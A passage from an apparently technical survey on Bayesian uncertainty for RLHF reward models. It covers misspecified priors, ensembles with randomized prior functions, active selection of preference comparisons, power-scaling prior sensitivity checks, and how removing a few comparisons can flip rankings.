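| 0.0001 | 10,000 |

A system can lose at most 1 per round, so the last bound is as large as T and guarantees nothing.

The example behind the lower bound for a poor prior has a safe action and a doubtful one. The safe action succeeds half the time under both models, so choosing it gives no information. The doubtful action succeeds more than half the time under the true model and less than half under the false one. With p = 0.0001 and T = 10,000, its true success rate is 85%. But the system starts out choosing it in only one round in 10,000, and there is a 37% chance that it never does, in which case it loses 3,536. The constants in the bound can matter a lot. For p = 0.01, the most the system could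 lose in this example is 354, and the proof guarantees only that it loses at least about 4.

The lower bounds also hold for longer lists of models, but Liu and Li only conjecture that the upper bounds do. Liu and Li assume no structure linking the models. A linear reward head has such structure, because each comparison gives information about many other responses. It may therefore learn much faster than the worst case suggests.

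Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, average over many tasks instead of fixing one true model. The true rewards for each task come from a distribution P, while the system assumes a different prior. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two, H the number of rounds per task, and B the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of two actions. Compared with Thompson sampling under the correct prior, the system loses at most

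2H²εB

The wrong prior changes the choice in a given round with probability at most 2ε on average, so it changes the course of the task with probability at most 2Hε. Such a change can reduce the reward by at most B in each of H rounds, so the expected loss is at most 2H²εB. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, this bound is 2 for a ten-round task and 50 for a 50-round task, where 50 is the largest possible loss. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loss can grow with H² in the worst case, using an example with many more actions than rounds. They are mainly interested in short tasks, such as recommending articles to a new visitor. Over very long runs, a prior that gives the truth even a tiny probability is generally enough.

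The bound is of little use for the prior precision λ of a reward head. Gaussian priors with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001 have a total variation distance of 0.80 in a single direction. For 4,096 independent weights, a 10% change in the standard deviation brings the distance close to 1.

Simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues show that correlations in the prior matter too. Each task had six actions in two groups of three, with highly correlated rewards within each group, and lasted ten rounds. A system that learned only the prior means from earlier tasks did better than one with a fixed wrong prior. A system that also learned the correlations eventually performed nearly as well as one with the correct prior.

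### Giving an ensemble a prior

A system can apply Thompson sampling to an ensemble by picking a member at random and treating it as a draw from the posterior. This works only if the members disagree where data are lacking. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) points out that bootstrapping, which trains each member on a different random resample of the data, does not ensure this. If an agent has never received a reward, every resample contains only zeros. All the members may then predict zero everywhere, leaving the agent with no reason to try anything new. The spread of Monte Carlo dropout's predictions stays the same when the training data are duplicated many times, so it doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates.

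Their remedy is to give each member a second network with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs. Where there are data, the first network learns to offset the random one, so the members agree. Elsewhere, their predictions differ because their random networks differ.

In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this method gives exact draws from the posterior. Suppose each numerical label is y = θᵀx plus noise of variance v, and the prior is N(0, I/λ). To create a member, draw θ₀ from the prior and add fresh noise of variance v to every label, which gives y′. Then find the w that minimizes

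Σ (y′ − (θ₀ + w)ᵀx)² / v + λ‖w‖²

Setting the slope to zero gives the member's total weights:

θ₀ + w = A⁻¹(Σ y′x/v + λθ₀), with A = Σ xxᵀ/v + λI

The added noise and θ₀ average to zero, which leaves the exact posterior mean, A⁻¹ Σ yx/v. For the covariance, the noise contributes Σ xxᵀ/v inside the brackets and θ₀ contributes λ² × (1/λ)I = λI. These add up to A, so the covariance is A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance.

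The table shows how leaving out either source of randomness changes the standard deviation across members for a single weight, with λ = 1, v = 1 and x = 1 for every observation.

| Observations | Both (exact posterior) | Random function only | Label noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The random function provides the uncertainty where there are no data, and the label noise provides most of it where there are plenty. Without label noise, making the random functions ten times larger could give the right standard deviation after 100 observations, but the standard deviation with no observations would be 10 instead of 1.

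*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limitation and tests it on classification tasks. It scores predictions about single outcomes and about several outcomes jointly. Joint predictions can reveal uncertainty that single predictions don't show. For example, if half of an ensemble's members predict 90% for a comparison and half predict 10%, the ensemble predicts 50% overall, the same as one whose members all predict 50%. But the split ensemble gives an 82% chance that two annotators agree on that comparison, while the other gives 50%.

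Adding random functions greatly improved joint predictions but had little effect on single ones. When Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned the size of the random functions for each problem, bootstrapping usually gave no further benefit. Bootstrapping helped when one setting had to serve all problems, and when the amount of noise varied between inputs. In one test of uneven noise, they gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in half the classes. Random functions alone barely improved on an ordinary ensemble in this test, but adding bootstrapping helped. Preference data may also have uneven noise, because some comparisons are obvious and others are close.

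### Choosing comparisons for language models

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) provided an early demonstration with language models. For each prompt, a small Gemini model generated 100 responses, and the system chose two for a simulated rater to compare. The reward model had ten heads on a frozen network, each pulled toward its random starting weights. The best method was double Thompson sampling, which draws two heads at random and picks the response each one scores highest. With about 3,000 comparisons, it matched the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome worked well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it spends queries on responses that earlier comparisons have already shown to be poor.

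Asghari and colleagues later scaled up this approach, using 100 heads with fixed random functions on a 9-billion-parameter model. Their system picks the pair of responses, out of 16, whose predicted outcome varies most across heads. They measured a tenfold reduction in labels at just under 20,000 comparisons and extrapolated a 1,000-fold reduction at a million. The measured reduction cannot be attributed to uncertainty estimates alone, because their system updates the policy continuously, whereas the ordinary RLHF baseline collects all its data from the starting policy. Continuous updating without uncertainty estimates also gave a large improvement.

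Cercola and colleagues used a Laplace approximation on a 70-million-parameter model. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy was 57.7% to 59.7%, depending on how they balanced uncertainty against predicted quality, compared with 56.1% for random selection. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 63.5% and random selection 54.9%, but this result comes from a single run. The best setting gave no weight to the variance term, although it still used a posterior draw to choose one of the two responses.

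The most informative pair for finding the best response may be poor training data. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, selected pairs of responses in various ways, and had a language model judge them. They then used the pairs to train a reward model and, separately, a policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in benchmark scores, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

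| How the pair is chosen | DPO policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best in one draw, worst in another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures because it tends to pick two good responses, and the policy learns little from pairs so close in quality. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large predicted gaps in quality outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Much of this benefit seems to come from the gap itself, because pairing the best and worst of all 30 responses gave improvements of 0.111 and 0.318 without any uncertainty estimate. That method requires the judge to rate every response, though.

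None of these experiments shows how the results depend on the width of the prior. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) tried three output scales for their heads, 0.1, 1 and 10, but reported results only for each method's best scale. Cercola and colleagues neither varied nor reported λ. Asghari and colleagues did not compare different sizes of random function. Melikidze and colleagues pulled their heads toward the random starting weights and weakened the pull over time, without comparing different strengths. The width probably matters more for Thompson sampling than for rules that pick the most uncertain pair. Doubling every standard deviation leaves the ranking of pairs by uncertainty roughly the same but makes Thompson sampling choose low-scoring responses more often.

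### Errors that new data can correct

Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the standard deviation ten times larger in a direction that the comparisons have never varied, as calculated earlier. An exploring system has a reason to request comparisons along this direction under either prior. After ten near-ties between responses one unit apart, the standard deviations are 0.62 and 0.63, so the choice of λ hardly matters. A conservative system avoids responses that differ in this direction. If its new labels come only from responses that its own policy produces, it may never get those ten comparisons, and the tenfold difference remains.

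A prior that is too wide makes an exploring system use some extra queries, but it can make a conservative system permanently avoid good responses. If the prior is too narrow, the exploring system may never try a response it underrates, and the conservative system may favor one it overrates. People can correct an overrating once they see the response, if someone collects their judgments.

Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) give an example of a system recovering from a wrong prediction. The simulated rater preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time. During training, a system using double Thompson sampling sometimes predicted a probability below 50% for that preference, but the upper end of its uncertainty interval stayed above 50%. After 40,000 queries, its prediction was above 50%. A system that chose its queries without uncertainty estimates still favored the wrong response.

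Exploration can also find rare responses. Suppose a kind of response appears once in 22,000 samples. With 20,000 prompts and two random responses per prompt, annotators would see about two examples. With 16 candidates per prompt, the policy would generate about 15, and an exploring system could send most of them to annotators if its ensemble disagreed about them. Exploration cannot find a kind of response that the policy never generates.

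Despite these advantages, exploration is not always the better choice. Showing a bad response to a paid annotator does little harm, but a deployed agent's bad action may be impossible to undo. Developers can explore while collecting labels and be conservative in deployment. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues for exploring during label collection, because developers who train on a fixed dataset cannot choose new questions for annotators based on what remains unknown.

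### Exploring with a wrong model of choice

New data correct a mistaken prior only if the system interprets them correctly. In the earlier example, annotators value each source at 1.39 but notice only which response has more sources, and they pick that response 80% of the time. Suppose a system that assumes Bradley–Terry can ask them about pairs that differ by one source or by three, and always chooses the kind whose predicted outcome is more uncertain.

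Once the posterior is fairly narrow, the system queries annotators about three-source pairs whenever its estimate is below about 0.83. Those answers pull the estimate toward 0.46, where it stays. If early answers happen to push the estimate above 0.83, the system queries annotators about one-source pairs instead, and the estimate settles at the true value of 1.39. In both cases, the final standard deviation is small, and the system correctly predicts that annotators choose the longer list 80% of the time.

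With an equal mix of pairs, an engineer could detect the wrong choice model by comparing its predictions with the raters' answers. Here the system no longer selects the pairs that would reveal the problem. Choosing some pairs at random would keep that check possible. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) and Asghari and colleagues simulated their raters with the Bradley–Terry formula, so their experiments could not show this failure.

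Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, found a similar problem in networks too small to fit the true function. They trained networks on 5,000 points from a wavy curve. The smaller networks made errors even within the range of the data, and neither dropout nor ensembles (with or without random prior functions) reliably showed where. Ensemble members can agree on the best available fit even when that fit is wrong. Networks trained to predict their own error variance did show where the errors were. But that variance also includes ordinary noise, so it is a poor guide for exploration, as is the width of a conformal interval.

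## Power-scaling checks on a fitted posterior

For a linear reward head, an analyst can quickly recompute a lower bound for several values of λ. Most Bayesian models have no such shortcut, and refitting a large one for every alternative prior can be too slow. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that usually needs only one fit. It estimates how the posterior would change if the prior or the likelihood were slightly stronger or weaker.

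### Reweighting the draws

Power-scaling means raising a density to a power α. Values above 1 strengthen the prior or likelihood, and values below 1 weaken it. Squaring the likelihood has the same effect as observing every comparison twice. The check has five steps:

1. Draw a large sample of parameter values θ from the fitted posterior, typically about 4,000.
2. Compute the prior density and the likelihood at each draw.
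3. Give each draw the weight prior(θ)^(α−1) to scale the prior, or likelihood(θ)^(α−1) to scale the likelihood.
4. Smooth the largest weights, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
5. Recompute the quantity of interest from the weighted draws and compare it with the original value.

The weights in step 3 are ratios of the new posterior to the old one. With a scaled prior, the new posterior is proportional to prior^α × likelihood and the old one to prior × likelihood, so the likelihood cancels.

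Step 4 is there because reweighting fails when a few draws carry nearly all the weight. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, to the largest weights and uses the fit to smooth them. Estimates become unreliable when the fitted shape parameter, k̂, exceeds 0.7. For small samples, *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives a stricter limit of 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of draws, so the limit is 0.5 for 100 draws.

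If the quantity of interest is the posterior mean of some function g(θ), its rate of change at α = 1 has a simple formula:

change in mean per doubling of α = ln 2 × Cov(g, log prior)

The covariance is over the posterior draws. If draws with high g tend to have low prior density, strengthening the prior lowers the posterior mean of g.

### The diagnostic and its threshold

A posterior's mean can stay the same while its spread changes, so Kallioinen and colleagues also compare whole distributions. They use the cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two cumulative distribution functions and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. They compute it for a 1% change in α in each direction and convert the average to a rate per doubling:

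D = [distance at α = 1.01 + distance at α = 1/1.01] / (2 log₂ 1.01)

They treat a D of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard Gaussian, they say this corresponds roughly to the mean moving by 0.3 standard deviations, or the standard deviation changing by 30%, when α changes by a factor of two. They add that analysts can choose another threshold to suit the problem.

In a direction that the comparisons never vary, the posterior equals the prior, so doubling α, which turns a Gaussian prior's λ into 2λ, cuts the posterior standard deviation by 29%. Computed numerically over the range that 4,000 draws typically cover, D is about 0.08, clearly above the threshold, although a 29% cut looks borderline under the 30% equivalence. That equivalence is only approximate, because the distance depends on how far the draws extend.

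D is also the same for every λ in such a direction, however wide the posterior is. The diagnostic can show that the prior sets the posterior's width, but not whether that width is reasonable.

When there are some data, D depends on the prior's share of the precision. If the posterior is Gaussian, the data add a to the prior's precision λ, and the likelihood peaks at the same value as the prior, then D is about 0.08 × λ/(a + λ) for the prior and 0.08 × a/(a + λ) for the likelihood. The prior's D exceeds the threshold only when the prior supplies more than about 60% of the precision. At an even split, both values of D are about 0.04 and neither triggers a warning, although cutting λ to a tenth would raise the standard deviation by 35%.

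### Reading the two sensitivities together

Kallioinen and colleagues interpret the prior and likelihood values jointly:

| Sensitivity to the prior | Sensitivity to the likelihood | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The data dominate |
| High | High | The prior and the data conflict |
| High | Low | The data carry little information compared with the prior |

The earlier example of annotators comparing responses that differ by one source shows two of these patterns. The next table gives the exact posterior mean of the reward per source, with the standard deviation in brackets, for λ = 0.01.

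| Comparisons won and lost | Fitted posterior | Prior with α = 2 | Likelihood with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 9.76 (5.64) | 7.40 (3.92) | 10.26 (5.52) |
| 9 and 1 | 2.66 (1.28) | 2.61 (1.24) | 2.42 (0.83) |

After ten unanimous choices, doubling the evidence hardly changes the posterior, but doubling the strength of the prior lowers the mean by 24% and the standard deviation by 30%. With one dissenting choice, doubling the evidence lowers the standard deviation by 35%, while doubling the strength of the prior lowers it by only 3%.

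Kallioinen and colleagues tested the diagnostic on the same problem, complete separation, in a simulation. They generated 1,000 data sets of 25 yes-or-no outcomes and fitted a logistic model of the correct form to each. For each data set, they counted how many observations they would have to remove before some combination of the inputs predicted every remaining outcome. Prior sensitivity was high when this number was zero or small, and low when it was large. The diagnostic can therefore flag a correct model only because a small data set is uninformative.

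Complete separation also occurred in real data, in measurements of 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes. All six coefficients had a prior D between 0.07 and 0.25, and four had a likelihood D below 0.05. A different prior would not have removed the sensitivity.

In a study that predicted body fat percentage from 13 simpler measurements, the prior and likelihood conflicted over the coefficient for wrist circumference. Every coefficient had a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates looked reasonable, but the wrist coefficient had a D of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Strengthening the prior moved it toward zero, and strengthening the likelihood moved it away.

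The cause was a difference in scale. Wrist circumference has a variance of 0.83 and abdomen circumference 102.65, so the wrist coefficient has to be much larger to have a comparable effect. When Kallioinen and colleagues matched each prior to the spread of its measurement, the wrist estimate went from −1.45 to −1.86 and the prior D fell to 0.00. ArviZ's *Prior and likelihood sensitivity checks*, a guide to a Python version of the method, repeats the original analysis and gets a prior value of 0.11 and a likelihood value of 0.16 for the wrist coefficient. The diagnosis is the same, although the likelihood value is quite different.

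A reward head can have the same problem if it uses one λ for all its features. A feature that varies little between responses needs a large weight to affect the score, and the shared prior makes large weights improbable.

### Applying the check to a reward model

A non-exhaustive search of research preprints found no study that applies power-scaling to a reward model. The calculation is simple for a linear head, but the analyst first has to choose what to test.

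Testing every weight would produce too many warnings, because a large head can have thousands of directions without data, many of which may not matter to any response the policy would produce. The *sensitivity diagnostic* page in the documentation for priorsense, Kallioinen and colleagues' R package, recommends focusing on meaningful parameters or derived quantities as models become more complex. In their model of head acceleration in a motorcycle crash, the parameters remained sensitive to the prior after the team widened it, but the predictions did not.

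For a conservative system, the most useful quantity to check is the lower bound on the score of the policy's preferred response, compared with the runner-up's lower bound. The analyst should first subtract a reference response's score from each score, because the scores are determined only up to a constant. A lower bound is a single number, so the analyst can track its change directly and use D for the distribution of the score difference.

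In the earlier example with k = 1, the lower bounds are 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 for response A and 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 for response B, so the system picks B. Suppose nearly all of A's uncertainty comes from the prior and nearly all of B's comes from the data. Scaling the prior by α then changes A's bound to 2.0 − 1.5/√α and leaves B's almost unchanged. The system switches to A once α exceeds 6.25. An engineer who considers a λ that much larger equally plausible has no firm basis for choosing B.

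For a linear head with a Laplace approximation, the analyst doesn't need any draws. Scaling the prior replaces λ with αλ in the formula for the variance of a score, s² = Σ z_j²/(a_j + λ). With the peak fixed, each doubling of α lowers s at an initial rate of 0.35·ρ·s, where

ρ = λ·Σ z_j²/(a_j + λ)² / s²

The corresponding rate for the likelihood is 0.35·(1 − ρ)·s, so ρ is the prior's share of the total sensitivity. Suppose a response has a component of 5 in a direction where the data contribute 100 to the curvature, and a component of 1 in a direction with no data. With λ = 0.1, s is 3.2 and ρ is 98%, even though most of the response lies in the direction that the data cover well.

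A high ρ shows which comparisons to collect. Ten near-ties between responses one unit apart in the uncovered direction would lower s from 3.2 to 0.8 and ρ from 98% to 2%. Changing λ would be a poor substitute, since no choice of λ would remove the warning in a direction without data. Kallioinen and colleagues also caution against adjusting priors repeatedly until the warnings disappear, and they intend the check to catch priors chosen by accident or left at a default.

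The analyst also has to scale the prior everywhere it appears. In *RewardUQ*, λ appears in both the training loss and the curvature, so changing it only in the curvature would miss its effect on the scores.

### Errors that power-scaling misses

Power-scaling cannot restore a hypothesis that the prior rules out, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The Gamma(1, 1) prior in Duan and colleagues' reward model is an exponential distribution with mean 1. Raising it to the power α changes the mean to 1/α but still rules out negative weights. A Gaussian prior with mean zero also keeps that mean when scaled, so the check cannot test the assumption that an unfamiliar feature adds nothing to the expected reward.

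A wrong model of human choice can also pass the check. For the annotators who notice only which list of sources is longer, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to an equal mix of comparisons gave 0.59 per source instead of 1.39. Doubling the strength of the likelihood would lower the standard deviation from 0.012 to 0.009 and leave the estimate at 0.59, while doubling the strength of the prior would change almost nothing. The analyst would correctly conclude that the data outweigh the prior, but the estimate would still be wrong because the model misdescribes how the annotators choose.

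The check is local, so extrapolating from it can mislead. In the example with A and B, A's lower bound initially rises by 0.52 per doubling of α. At that rate, A would overtake B at α = 3.3, but it actually does so at α = 6.25. Computing the range of conclusions over a class of priors avoids this problem.

A flat prior stays flat when raised to any power, so scaling it never triggers a warning, even in directions where it leaves the posterior unbounded.

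If λ in a hierarchical prior has its own Gamma prior, the analyst should scale only that prior, not the Gaussian distribution of the weights given λ, because scaling both changes the weights twice. Kallioinen and colleagues show that warnings can also miss affected parameters. In their example, a hierarchical model of a treatment for ear infections, an unreasonable prior on the precision parameter triggered a warning for that parameter but not for the treatment effects, although the effects differed from those under more reasonable priors, so a warning about one parameter can be the only sign of a problem in others.

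Reweighting can fail when a model has many parameters. Suppose the data constrain none of a head's 4,096 weights. At α = 1.01, the effective sample size is about 82% of the number of draws. At α = 1.25, a default setting in ArviZ's plots, it is less than one per 10³⁶ draws. With the 786,432 adapter parameters in Kuśmierczyk and colleagues' experiment, reweighting could fail this way even at α = 1.01. The analyst can avoid the problem by using the variance formula, if the posterior is a Laplace approximation, or by retraining the model with a different λ.

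The k̂ diagnostic can also test the Laplace approximation itself. The analyst draws from the fitted Gaussian and weights each draw by the ratio of the true posterior density to the Gaussian density. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* predicts that k̂ will rise with the number of parameters, and notes that an approximation can still be useful when k̂ is large.

Power-scaling checks cannot be applied directly to ordinary ensembles. According to priorsense's *getting started* guide, the check needs the log-prior and log-likelihood at each posterior draw. The members of an ensemble are not draws from a stated posterior, and their random starting weights have no prior density. For linear heads trained by plain gradient descent, where the spread of the starting weights acts as a prior, an engineer can approximate the check by dividing that spread by √α and retraining. Each value of α requires a new ensemble.

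### Removing a few comparisons

Scaling the likelihood changes the weight of all comparisons equally, so it may not reveal that a conclusion depends on a handful of them. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how much a result would change without the most influential small fraction of the data. Trying every subset is impractical, so they use a derivative to estimate the effect of removing each observation, then add up the largest effects in one direction. Refitting without the selected observations shows whether the conclusion actually changes.

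One of their examples is a trial of small business loans with about 16,500 Mexican households. The estimated effect on profit was −4.55 dollars every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to +0.4, and removing 15 households changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose annotators prefer the response with more sources in 51% of 60,000 comparisons. The preference is 4.9 standard errors from an even split, but removing 1,201 of the comparisons that favored more sources, about 2% of the data, would reverse it. With 600,000 comparisons and the same 51%, the preference would be 15.5 standard errors away, and removing about 2% in the same way would still reverse it. Broderick and colleagues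 show that this sensitivity depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in individual observations, and that even a correctly specified model can be sensitive.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to public leaderboards that fit Bradley–Terry scores to votes between language models. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models. In both votes, one of the top two had lost to a much lower-ranked model. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

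Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that treats models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, but removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place. By contrast, removing a random 1% of the votes left the same model on top in 77 of 100 trials. Much of the sensitivity came from how close the leaders were. When Huang and colleagues excluded every comparison involving the second-place model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of 2.

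For a reward model, a swap between two nearly equal responses usually matters little. A larger concern is a lower bound that depends on a few comparisons of an unusual kind. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, extend the method to Bayesian posteriors, including bounds of the form mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. They reuse the posterior draws, as power-scaling does. To a first approximation, removing one observation changes the posterior mean of g by

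−Cov(g, log-likelihood of that observation)

Scaling the likelihood sums these covariances over the whole data set, so large effects with opposite signs can cancel. The removal check instead selects observations whose effects all have the same sign.

Power-scaling and removing comparisons reveal different weaknesses. If the compared options never differ along some direction, removing comparisons doesn't change the posterior in that direction, so only power-scaling can show that the prior sets the uncertainty there. In the example with nine wins and one loss, power-scaling suggests that the data dominate, but removing the loss brings back complete separation and raises the posterior mean from 2.7 to 9.7 and the standard deviation from 1.3 to 5.7.

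Both versions of the removal check can miss a sensitive result. Huang and colleagues point out that several observations can have a large effect together even if none has much effect alone. Nguyen and colleagues found their approximation accurate for simple models such as linear regression, but less reliable for hierarchical ones. Refitting without the selected comparisons confirms the sensitivity if the decision changes, but if it doesn't, removing another small set of comparisons might still change it.
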